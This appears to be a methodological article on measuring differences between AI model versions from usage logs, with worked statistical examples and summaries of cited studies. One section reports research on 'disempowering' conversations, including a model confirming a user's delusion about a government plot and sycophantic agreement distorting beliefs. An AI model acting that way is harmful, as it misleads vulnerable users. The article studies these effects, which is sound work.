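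Access to the tool added about 54 words (49%) to the median petition but did not bring more support. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 points, though the margin of error (−6.4 to +1.3) includes no change. Trends in the four countries had been parallel before the tool arrived, and looked parallel again once Australia had it too. The results were similar among people who had written petitions both with and without access, so new users can't fully explain them.

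With only one comparison country, a major news event in Australia during those weeks could have distorted the results. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India as additional controls, and the findings held. A company that released a model version in some countries first could run the same checks. Like the petition study, it would estimate the effect of access, since not everyone with access to a new version uses it.

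### When everyone changes version on the same day

After an overnight replacement, nobody is left on the old version. The analyst can still ask whether the outcome changed more abruptly at the launch than its earlier course would predict. This is an interrupted time series, and its simplest form is:

rate in week t = a + b × t + c × (1 from the launch onwards, 0 before) + d × (weeks since launch)

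Here *a* and *b* describe the level and slope before the launch, *c* is the jump at the launch, and *d* is the change in slope afterwards.

Suppose the share of abandoned tasks starts at 2.0% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week for the twelve weeks before launch. The trend predicts 2.6% for the launch week, but the actual figure is 2.9%, a jump of 0.3 points. The share then keeps rising at the old pace. Comparing the average for the twelve weeks before the launch with the average for the next twelve would give a difference of 0.9 points, three times the jump, because it includes the existing rise.

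This method accounts for gradual trends, provided they would have continued, but it can't separate the effect of the version from that of anything else that changed abruptly on the same day. Tribbia rejects a closely related method for model launches because marketing and public attention can jump at the same time. A company can also change the product around a model within a few weeks, as happened with Claude Code's effort, software and system prompt in spring 2026.

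Google's design tool had a replacement of this kind in the middle of its A/B test, when a single newer model took over from a combination of models. Both groups in the test got the upgrade. In the control group, the changes were large:

| Control group | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Server errors | 1.303% | 0.328% |
| Tasks finished within 60 seconds | 47.4% | 53.2% |
| Tasks taking over 180 seconds | 6.1% | 10.1% |
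| Thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 screens | 0.270 | 0.171 |

Zhang and colleagues do not attribute these differences to the upgrade, because traffic and seasons change too. In their data, each task produced about 1.7 screens before the upgrade and 1.2 after, so thumbs-down ratings fell by 37% per screen but by 56% per task. The new model may have produced fewer screens for the same request, or users may have started asking for different things. By contrast, the test of the experimental feature compared users who had the same model on the same days, so the upgrade did not undermine that comparison.

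Asking a model the same questions every day keeps changes in users from affecting the results. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) did this with several models. GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly on 2 October 2024, which matches an update to a newer release under the same name on 2–3 October. None of the other models without internet access shifted in the same way that day, so the cause is unlikely to be something that affected all the models. But the researchers could not explain other jumps on 24 September. If a new version had launched that day, someone might easily have attributed those jumps to it.

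The other models in that study work as control series, like the control groups in drug research. *Real-World Effectiveness of Adjuvant Oxaliplatin Chemotherapy in Stage III Colon Cancer* examined survival before and after reimbursement for oxaliplatin began. It found no significant effect overall, with or without a one-year transition period, though survival did improve faster among high-risk patients. Mack and colleagues had estimated a 25% lower death rate with the same drug. The contrast shows how much a conclusion may depend on the choice of design, but not which study is right, because the two covered different patients and addressed somewhat different questions.

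### Using the tasks people did before the launch

Tribbia proposes a different way to learn from an overnight replacement. A new version rarely improves equally at everything, so people who do different kinds of work experience different improvements on the same day. The method has four steps:

1. Record what share of each user's requests went to each kind of task before the launch, and keep those shares fixed.
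2. Get a quality score for each version on each kind of task, for example from human raters.
3. Multiply each user's shares by the scores and add up the results.
4. Subtract the average for all users of that version.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are:

Q(i, t) = Σ w(i, c) × q(c, v(t))

centred Q(i, t) = Q(i, t) − average Q for version v(t)

Here w(i, c) is the share of user i's earlier use that was task c, and q(c, v(t)) is how well the version in use at time t does that task. A statistical model then tests whether people with a higher centred score use the product more. It includes a separate term for each version, which absorbs anything that affects all users equally, such as publicity or a holiday.

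The shares have to come from before the launch because people may bring more coding to a version that is much better at it.

The method assumes that, among users of the same version with similar recorded characteristics, no other factor links their task shares to their later engagement. Tribbia gives the example of software engineers, whose use changes over time differently from creative writers' for reasons unrelated to quality. A September launch could easily violate the assumption, because students who mostly write essays would return that month whichever version was available.

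Tribbia's own quality scores show another difficulty. Coding rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. For two users who do only these tasks, the formula gives:

| User's earlier tasks | Quality, old scores | Quality, new scores | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% writing | 3.36 | 4.28 | 0.92 |
| 20% coding, 80% writing | 2.93 | 3.90 | 0.97 |

The two users' improvements are nearly equal. Most of the contrast between them exists because the model was already better at coding. If programmers use the product on more days because their jobs require it, the method could mistake this for an effect of quality. Tribbia adjusts for earlier engagement to reduce this risk, but the risk remains unless the adjustment fully captures the difference.

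The method has been tried only on synthetic data. The data covered 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three versions, with a known effect of quality on the number of active days. The method recovered 81–88% of that effect, depending on the statistical model. Four alternatives recovered 62–78%, and the one that used current task shares recovered the least. When Tribbia shuffled the quality scores among users, the estimated effect disappeared, as it should.

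According to Tribbia, the missing 12–19% comes from the fact that a few weeks of use are only a rough guide to what someone normally does. Using three weeks of earlier records instead of seven lowered the recovery from 87% to 78%. Dividing the estimate by a measure of how stable the shares were (0.876 / 0.861) gave 1.017, close to the true value of 1. But the same correction moved two other estimates further from their true values. The estimate for session length went from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true effect was 0.4, and the estimate for the risk of leaving went from −0.817 to −0.949, when the true effect was −0.6. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true effect, so they can't check whether the correction has helped.

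Even if the method works on real users, it has a different purpose from most version comparisons. It estimates how quality affects engagement, and the analyst must already know the quality of each version. So it can't be used to find out whether version B abandons more tasks or flatters people more than version A.

### The rise in disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study of Claude users, shows how hard it can be to explain a change over time. It measured "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. In one severe example, a model confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

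Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, sampled by month from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The same classification system labelled the interactions from every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

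Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharp increase. Sharma and colleagues note the timing but do not attribute the increase to any version. They point out that it took several months, while a release alone should cause a more sudden jump. This is only weak evidence against an effect of the new models, since users may have switched to them gradually.

A change in topics explains at most part of the trend. The six riskiest topics, which include mental health and personal relationships, took up a growing share of the feedback, while the share about software development fell. But the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within the risky topics. More users also showed signs of vulnerability. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to give feedback.

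Better models could also have raised the rate without causing any more harm. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 because the model failed at something basic and 500 for other reasons, and 20 of the second group are disempowering. The rate is 2%. If a new version halves the basic failures and nothing else changes, users rate only 750 conversations, and the same 20 now make up 2.7%. Sharma and colleagues consider this kind of shift possible, and it could also occur within a single topic.

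Anthropic says in its summary that it "can't pinpoint why" the rate rose. It also reports that sycophantic agreement was the most common way conversations risked distorting someone's beliefs, but that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. The decline makes a change in users or in feedback a somewhat more plausible explanation, but the two findings may not cover the same kinds of conversation.

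Comparing different Claude models within the same month would remove the effect of changes common to all of them. At least late in the period, people were using several models at the same time. In one week of December 2025, about 60% of the sampled conversations used Sonnet 4.5, and the rest used other models. Such a comparison would still have to account for which people chose each model, what they talked about and why they left a rating.

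## How should differences in task mix be adjusted for?

The task mix, meaning each kind of task's share of a version's traffic, can change a lot within a few months. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index compares Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 with its February 2026 sample. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and work hardly changed (46% to 45%, according to the news site The Decoder). Anthropic attributes part of the change to students' winter holidays and part to new sign-ups by more casual users. Holidays can't explain all of the fall in coursework, because the trade site PPC Land reports that coursework's share dropped by 5 points even in countries where term was under way, compared with 12 points where students were on break.

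The February sample coincides with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison of the new model's first week with records from November would reflect differences in task mix as well as differences between the models.

The mix also changes from day to day. In the June edition, Anthropic reports that personal use makes up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A version launched on a Friday evening would receive only weekend traffic for its first two days.

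### Giving both versions the same mix

Standardisation applies the same task mix to both versions. In the invented example of coding and personal advice, the old version gave bad answers to 1% of coding requests and the new version to 0.8%. For advice requests, the rates were 8% and 7%. The table shows each version's overall rate of bad answers under three task mixes.

| Mix | Old version | New version | Difference |
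|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% advice (the old version's mix) | 2.4% | 2.04% | −0.36 points |
| 65% coding, 35% advice (all requests combined) | 3.45% | 2.97% | −0.48 points |
| 50% coding, 50% advice (the new version's mix) | 4.5% | 3.9% | −0.6 points |

The new version is better in every row. The raw comparison is between the old version's 2.4% in the first row and the new version's 3.9% in the last, which makes the new version look 1.5 points worse.

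The right mix depends on what the analyst wants to know. The first row shows what would have happened if the old version's requests had gone to the new version. The last row shows how much the new version helps with the requests it gets now. When a version improves at some tasks and gets worse at others, the choice of mix can change which version looks better. A third version with rates of 0.5% for coding and 9% for advice would beat the old version on the old mix (2.2% against 2.4%) but lose to it on the even mix (4.75% against 4.5%). Analysts should therefore publish the rate for each task, so that readers can apply their own mix.

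The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised a way to divide a raw difference into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates. Let s be a task's share of a version's requests and r the rate of bad answers on that task:

- mix part: Σ (s_new − s_old) × (r_old + r_new) / 2
- behaviour part: Σ (r_new − r_old) × (s_old + s_new) / 2

For the example, the steps are:

1. Coding's share fell by 0.3, and its average rate is 0.9%, which contributes −0.27 points.
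2. Advice's share rose by 0.3, and its average rate is 7.5%, which contributes +2.25 points. The mix part is therefore +1.98 points.
3. The rate for coding fell by 0.2 points, and its average share is 0.65, which contributes −0.13 points.
4. The rate for advice fell by 1 point, and its average share is 0.35, which contributes −0.35 points. The behaviour part is therefore −0.48 points.

The two parts add up to the raw rise of 1.5 points. Averaging the two mixes avoids favouring either one. With the old mix alone, the behaviour part would be −0.36 and the mix part +1.86.

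The name "behaviour part" can mislead, because that part includes everything that changed within a task. If people began asking for advice about harder situations, that change would count as behaviour too.

How much users leave to Claude's judgement differs between Claude Code and chat or Cowork, and Anthropic divided this gap in a similar way. About two thirds of it came from users delegating more on the same tasks, and the other third came from a different mix of outputs.

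### When there are too many groups for a table

With thirty kinds of task, forty countries, three payment plans and two products, an analyst would need 7,200 separate rates for each version, one for each combination, and many combinations would have few or no requests. Matching, propensity-score weighting and doubly robust estimation are three ways to avoid this problem. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews all three for studies that use text. In the formulas below, x(i) is what the log recorded about request i before the model answered, and y(i) is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise.

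**Matching** fills in the missing outcome for each request from similar requests that went to the other version:

ŷ(i, v) = y(i) if version v answered request i; otherwise the average y of its matches

effect = (1/n) × Σ [ŷ(i, B) − ŷ(i, A)]

Close matches become scarce as the number of recorded characteristics grows. The analyst then has to decide how much two matched requests may differ and drop those without an acceptable match, so the estimate applies only to the requests that remain. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, had to do this when they compared citations of political science articles by women with those of other articles. On average, the matched articles by women were three years older than the full set and 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author.

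**Weighting** keeps all the requests but counts some more than others. If π(x) is a request's propensity score for version B, then:

B's rate = (1/n) × Σ y(i) / π(x(i)), over the requests B answered

A's rate = (1/n) × Σ y(i) / (1 − π(x(i))), over the requests A answered

In the coding and advice example, the new version answered 5,000 of the 13,000 coding requests, so each counts as 2.6 requests. It answered 5,000 of the 7,000 advice requests, so each counts as 1.4. Its 40 bad coding answers become 104 and its 350 bad advice answers become 490. That makes 594 bad answers in 20,000, or 2.97%, the same as the middle row of the table.

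Weighting becomes unstable when some scores are close to 0 or 1. If a kind of request had a 1% chance of going to B, each one that did would count as 100 requests, and a single bad answer could move the result. There are two common remedies. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) leaves out cases with scores below 0.03 or above 0.97, which changes the group the result describes. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) replaces extreme scores with 0.1 or 0.9, which keeps every case but gives some the wrong weight.

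**Doubly robust estimation** adds a second model, q(B, x), which predicts B's rate of bad answers for requests of each kind. It averages the predictions and then uses the weights to correct their errors:

B's rate = (1/n) × Σ [q(B, x(i)) + b(i) × (y(i) − q(B, x(i))) / π(x(i))]

Here b(i) is 1 if B answered the request and 0 if A did. The analyst does the same for A and subtracts.

The estimate is correct if either the prediction model or the propensity model is right. If the prediction model wrongly gives 3.9%, the new version's raw rate, for every request, it predicts 195 bad answers for the 5,000 coding requests, when there were 40, and 195 for the 5,000 advice requests, when there were 350. The errors, actual minus predicted, are −155 and +155. Weighted by 2.6 and 1.4, they become −403 and +217, which sum to −186. Dividing by 20,000 requests lowers the estimate by 0.93 percentage points,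 from 3.9% to the correct 2.97%. But if the propensity model is also wrong and gives every request a score of one half, the errors get equal weights and cancel, so the estimate stays at 3.9%.

*Doubly robust matching estimators for high dimensional confounding adjustment* (Antonelli, Cefalu and colleagues, 2016) gives matching the same protection by pairing cases on both the propensity score and the predicted outcome. Frauen and colleagues recommend a related method, double machine learning, for AI logs. It uses flexible models to predict both the outcome and the choice of version, and estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. None of these methods helps with a confounder missing from x, because both models would lack it.

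### Turning requests into task labels

A log contains text, so each request needs a task label before any of these methods can be applied. Usually the analyst defines a list of categories, and a language model assigns each request to one. Anthropic assigns conversations to entries in O*NET, an American database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and to narrower clusters of similar requests. In the January edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) also labelled conversations as work, personal or educational.

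Adjusting for task labels can change a result noticeably. In the February data, conversations by people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, in Claude's own assessment, than those of newer users. Comparing people within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points. When Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use, the gap grew to about 4 points. Differences in tasks therefore accounted for part of the raw gap, and adding more adjustments doesn't always shrink an estimate.

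Labeling mistakes weaken the adjustment, even if they are equally common for both versions. In the next table, the language model has mislabeled a random 10% of coding requests as advice and a random 10% of advice requests as coding.

| Label | Old version: bad answers | New version: bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Coding" | 88 of 7,400 (1.2%) | 71 of 5,000 (1.4%) |
| "Advice" | 152 of 2,600 (5.8%) | 319 of 5,000 (6.4%) |

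The new version is better at both tasks but now looks worse at both because some requests are mislabelled. Ten percent of its "coding" requests are really about advice, compared with under 3% of the old version's. Nearly a third of the old version's "advice" requests are really about coding, which is easier. Standardising on the old version's labels gives the new version a rate of 2.7% instead of the true 2.04%.

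If people check a random sample of the labels, the analyst can estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs and use that to estimate the true rates, provided the mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer was bad. Keith and colleagues regard the wider problem of errors in labels made from text as unsolved.

### Adjusting for the text itself

A short list of categories leaves out most of what a request contains. Researchers who study social media and academic papers have tried to adjust for the whole text instead.

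Roberts and colleagues match documents on both their topics and how strongly their wording predicts the treatment, because a text's topic or particular words in it can be a confounder. They studied censorship on the Chinese site Weibo and warn that matching on the propensity score alone could pair a post about protests with one about pornography, because censors were equally likely to remove either. A person reading such a pair can't tell whether the matching has worked.

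A test of the method used 3,201 real articles, with a simulated treatment and outcome that both depended on whether an article used quantitative methods. The matching used the articles' text but not that variable. The true effect was −0.2. Over 1,000 simulations, the unadjusted estimate had an average error of −0.113, which text matching reduced to −0.022. However, matching discarded more than half of the articles, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 83% of the time.

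Veitch and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to produce embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) that predict both the treatment and the outcome, since a feature that predicts only one of them can't be a confounder. They tested this on 11,778 computer science papers with simulated conference acceptance decisions. The true effect of including a theorem on acceptance was 0.06, and the unadjusted estimate was 0.14. Adjusting with the specially trained embeddings gave 0.07 to 0.09. Ready-made BERT embeddings gave −0.25 or lower, which was much worse than not adjusting. A simple topic model did as well as the specially trained embeddings on these papers, but did worse on a second dataset, made up of Reddit comments.

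Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, give one reason why ready-made embeddings are awkward to use. Information about a confounder may be spread over all the numbers in the embedding. That suits neural networks, but not methods that pick out a few important numbers, such as the lasso, or that split the data on one number at a time, such as decision trees.

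The conclusion can also depend on the method. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (Weld, West and colleagues, 2020) applied nine methods to the same Reddit data. Some found a statistically significant effect and others did not, even when they predicted the treatment about equally well. In a further 648 experiments on partly simulated data, almost every method reported a significant effect in cases where there was none. Methods built on newer language models did best. Today's models are far better still, but that alone doesn't show that methods using them no longer produce false effects. Keith and colleagues advise against adjusting for all the available text without having people check what the method has extracted.

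Using too much of the text can also destroy overlap. Neubrander and colleagues study cases where the words themselves are the treatment, such as "loved" or "hated" in a review. Something similar could happen in an AI log if a system prompt names the model version or a user mentions the new release. A classifier could then identify the version almost perfectly, and requests that were otherwise alike would no longer look comparable. The paper's proof implies that if a classifier can guess the version from the text with 1% error, at most 10% of requests can have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9.

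Analysts can mask words that reveal the model version before converting the text into numbers. Version names and software release numbers are obvious candidates in an AI log. Roberts and colleagues give another reason to remove such words, which is that adjusting for something that affects the choice of treatment (here, the model version) but has no other link to the outcome can amplify bias from unrecorded confounders.

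### Only what comes before the first reply

An analyst should adjust only for what precedes the model's first reply, because everything from that reply on depends partly on the model. Roberts and colleagues warn that conditioning on text that results from the treatment introduces bias. Medical researchers follow the same rule. *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, for example, describes a 2023 study that matched intensive-care patients on notes staff wrote at admission.

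Adjusting for later turns can hide a real effect or create a false one. In both hypothetical examples below, each version gets 1,000 similar requests, assigned by coin toss, so comparing the totals is fair.

| | Version A: failures | Version B: failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | |
| User doesn't correct the first reply | 18 of 900 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| User corrects the first reply | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
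| All conversations | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |
| **Case 2** | | |
| One reply is enough | 2 of 100 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Several replies | 58 of 900 (6.4%) | 52 of 600 (8.7%) |
| All conversations | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

In the first case, B misunderstands more requests, so more users have to correct it and more conversations fail. An analyst who adjusts for corrections would find no difference between the versions in any row, because B raises the failure rate only by causing more corrections.

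In the second case, the versions fail equally often. Half of the requests are easy, with a failure rate of 2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 10%. B finishes most of the easy ones in a single reply, so its longer conversations mostly involve hard requests. Adjusting for conversation length therefore makes B look worse, although the only difference is that it needs fewer replies.

Many natural labels break this rule. If a language model reads the whole transcript before it picks a category, the answer can influence the label. The June edition of the Economic Index labels conversations by what Claude produced, such as an explanation, a document or an app. These labels are sensible for describing how people use Claude, but they would be a poor basis for comparing versions. If someone asks for help with a career change, one version might write a few paragraphs of guidance and the next a formal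 plan, so the same request would count as two different tasks.

Comparisons of agents should also not adjust for the number of files read or commands run. Frauen and colleagues treat the documents an agent retrieves as a step between the request and the result, so adjusting for them would remove part of the effect.

The analyst should therefore give the labelling model only the system prompt, the user's opening message and any attached files. The analyst can also include the account's history from before its first session with either version. Some labels will be vague, because people often explain what they want gradually. A conversation that ends in a blog post may open with little more than "help me write something". A vague label is still safer than a precise one that depends on the answer given by the version being compared.

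### Easy and hard requests under one label

Even with correct labels, some bias remains if B's coding requests are harder than A's.

The analyst can have a language model estimate a request's difficulty from the opening message. Anthropic already estimates how many years of schooling someone would need to understand a prompt, and the average on Claude.ai fell from 12.2 to 11.9 between November and February. But schooling is a rough guide to difficulty, since a plainly worded request to fix a program can be very hard. The analyst can check a measure by testing whether it predicts failure among requests to the same version. If it doesn't, adjusting for it won't remove the bias caused by differences in difficulty.

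Repeating the analysis with progressively finer labels also helps. If the gap between versions is 3 points with ten categories, 2 points with a hundred and 1.2 points with a thousand, it will probably keep shrinking, so none of these figures is a good estimate of the effect. A gap that stays the same is more reassuring, but only about the kinds of difficulty that show up in the text.

### Tasks that only one version receives

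Finer labels also produce more categories in which one version has no requests. Keith and colleagues cite a proof that strict overlap becomes impossible as the number of characteristics grows. With broad labels, the problem may be small for versions released a few months apart. Almost all the tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample.

Some tasks are new, though. Suppose version B can edit video, version A can't, and video makes up 10% of B's requests. On the other 90%, A would fail 4% of the time. A's failure rate on B's full mix could be anything from 3.6%, if it never failed at video, to 13.6%, if it always did. A statistical model would still produce a single figure for A, but the video part of it would be a guess based on other tasks.

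The analyst can instead compare the versions only on tasks that both received, and report the share of each version's requests that this excludes. For video, the analyst can use the log to estimate how often B fails, but not to tell whether B is better or worse than A.

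## What if users change how they work when the model changes?

The adjustments so far deal with differences that existed before anyone used the new version. Users may also change how they work because of it, for example by writing shorter prompts, bringing harder tasks or no longer checking each step. The new version causes this user adaptation, so it isn't a confounder, and whether to remove it from a comparison depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

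Suppose version A abandons 5% of the tasks its users bring, and version B would abandon 3% of the same tasks. Two months after the switch, half of B's tasks are harder ones that users wouldn't have given to A, and B abandons 7% of those. Its overall rate is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 7% = 5%, the same as A's. A safety researcher studying the effect of the new training needs the 2-point fall on the same tasks, while a company predicting how many abandoned tasks its customers will complain about needs the unchanged overall rate. Standardising on A's task mix would give the researcher's answer, provided the labels separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it would mislead the company.

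### Old prompts on a new model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, divide the gain from an upgrade into two parts. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average quality of a model's output for a set of prompts:

- model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)
- prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

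The two add up to the whole difference between people using the old model and people using the new one.

To measure them, the researchers ran an online experiment in December 2023 with OpenAI's image models DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Each of the 1,893 participants in the analysis saw a target image and had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts, and participants didn't know which they had. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target.

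People with DALL-E 3 (without rewriting) scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the difference in length grew with each attempt. Some weeks later, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
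| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The model therefore accounted for about 51% of the gain and prompting for about 49%. Automatically rewriting people's prompts erased 58% of the gain, apparently because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target image or changed what people had meant.

The even split is uncertain. The p-value for the prompting effect (0.024) implies a margin of error from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting could account for a small share of the gain or nearly all of it. The split also depends on the order of the two steps. If the prompts change first, while people still have DALL-E 2, they add only 0.0020, which is not distinguishable from zero. Changing the model then adds the other 0.0144, or 88% of the gain. Both orders are valid, but the longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them, so much of the gain came from the combination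 of the two. Anyone who reports that "half the improvement came from users" should say which order they used.

### Better models can also make people try less hard

The same paper includes a simple mathematical model of why people adapt. If θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompts, then:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Each unit of effort costs k, and the user chooses the effort that makes quality minus cost as large as possible:

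best effort = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

Jahani and colleagues write that effort rises with capability. Their formula gives this result only while capability times skill (θs) is less than e × k, or about 2.7 times the cost of effort (k). Above that point, the best effort falls as the model improves. For example, with a skill of 1 and a cost of 0.1, an upgrade from a capability of 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the best effort from 3.5 to 2.6. Quality rises from 0.50 to 0.875, but it would have reached about 0.94 if effort had stayed at 3.5. The model effect is therefore +0.44 and the prompting effect is −0.06.

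So in theory, adaptation can make a new version look better or worse than it would on the old prompts. In the image experiment, people put in more effort. Evidence from text models is less direct, and some of it suggests they put in less. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from prompts that spelled out the requested action to prompts that left the model to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much they can leave out. But the prompts from the two years probably came largely from different people, so the shift could also reflect a change in who was sharing conversations.

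*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a working product from Claude 3 Haiku to another text model, Nova 2 Lite. Neither automatic nor manual rewriting produced a prompt clearly better than the one tuned for the old model. Some automatically rewritten prompts reduced errors on the basic test set, mostly because the model declined to answer more often, but accuracy fell on a second set. In that product, the prompting effect seems to have been close to zero. This is consistent with the image experiment, because a fixed instruction that developers have already refined may leave less room for improvement than a beginner's first ten attempts.

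In the WildChat logs, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026) found that people's ways of phrasing requests usually settled within three to five sessions. They then examined 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These users' last few GPT-3.5 sessions were phrased almost alike, but their first few GPT-4 sessions differed from those about as much as a typical beginner's sessions differ from one another. The new model may have prompted them to experiment again, but they chose when to switch and may have done so because they had a new kind of request. The sessions on either side of a switch are also further apart in time than a run of sessions before it. Repeating the measurement for people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same weeks would show how much of the difference appears without a switch.

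### Do experienced users get better, or do the others leave?

If people improve with practice, a later version will look better because its users have had more practice. Such learning could explain why Anthropic found that long-standing Claude users succeeded more often than newer ones, by 3 to 5 percentage points depending on the adjustments.

Anthropic says the gap could also arise because people who joined early were more skilled from the start, or because people who got poor results left. The data contain nobody who signed up a year ago and has since stopped using Claude. Such departures could produce a gap of this size without any learning. For example, among 100 new users, half might succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group left within six months, the average among those who remained would rise to 73.3%.

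Following the same people over time is a better test. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. Task completion rose by only 0–2%, and the complexity of people's messages by 6–10%. The changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Heavy users completed more tasks than light users, but had done so from their earliest conversations.

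These results make learning a less likely explanation for most of Anthropic's gap, but they don't rule it out. The Copilot data cover six months of an older product that people used largely to look up facts, and there may be little to learn about using it that way. The completion label is also weak. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test sample, and the AI classifier often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had not asked for anything in particular. Anthropic's measure has a related weakness, because Claude itself judges whether a conversation succeeded. If experienced users state their goals more clearly, Claude may recognise their successes more easily.

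An analyst with a company's full log can check the explanations separately. They can compare the first month of people who stayed with the first month of people who later left to see how much departures matter. They can also compare the first months of people who joined in different seasons to see how newcomers have changed. If the same people still improve over time, they could be learning, but the analyst has to rule out that a better model arrived in the meantime.

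### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Even in a randomised test, the effect of a new version can change as people get used to it. Software companies distinguish a novelty effect, in which people use something more at first because it is new, from a primacy effect, in which its use grows as people adopt it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com home page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button went up by 28%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day, probably because people had been clicking in confusion when their usual page didn't open. Microsoft stopped the test early.

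Users might also send more messages in the first week after a model launch because they are enthusiastic, because their old prompts no longer work and they have to repeat requests, or both. Zhu and colleagues note that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that their usual ways of prompting worked less well.

Sadeghi and colleagues explain a design that separates the effect of a change from the effect of getting used to it. It needs three random groups. One gets the new software at once, one gets it later, and one keeps the old software. Here is how that might look for model versions in the fifth week of an invented test:

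| Group | Tasks abandoned in week 5 |
|---|---|
| Still on A | 4.0% |
| Moved to B this week | 2.8% |
| On B since week 1 | 3.4% |

The share of tasks abandoned is 1.2 points lower with B than with A among people who have just moved to B, but only 0.6 points lower among people who have had B for a month. Both groups use B on the same dates, so the 0.6-point difference between them comes from how a month with B changed its users, for example by making them more ambitious. A company that releases a version to random groups in stages would get all three groups (still on A, new to B and a month into B) without extra work.

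With only two groups, Sadeghi and colleagues estimate the change by comparing the gap between A and B early in the test with the gap later on. This takes less organising and gives more precise estimates, but it makes seasonal changes easier to mistake for adaptation. If B is especially good at homework and term starts in week 4, the gap will widen even if users don't adapt. They also warn against sorting users by how many days they have spent with the new software, because the users with the most days are usually the most loyal.

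### Handing more work to agents

With agents, users may adapt most in how much they delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The models improved over that period, but the number of weekly users also grew more than fivefold, fastest outside software development. The increase therefore combines the effects of better models, more practice and different users.

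Delegation also changes what a log's signals mean. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, while beginners approve each action and so have less need to interrupt. An analyst who counts interruptions as a sign of bad behaviour would find that a version looks worse as its users gain experience. (These figures compare people at different stages, so they could also partly reflect who stays.)

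The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases and argues that better models alone would have caused jumps. The smooth increase is reasonable evidence against an immediate effect of each release. It is weaker evidence against a delayed effect, because the stretches would also lengthen gradually if users needed several weeks to discover what a new model can do.

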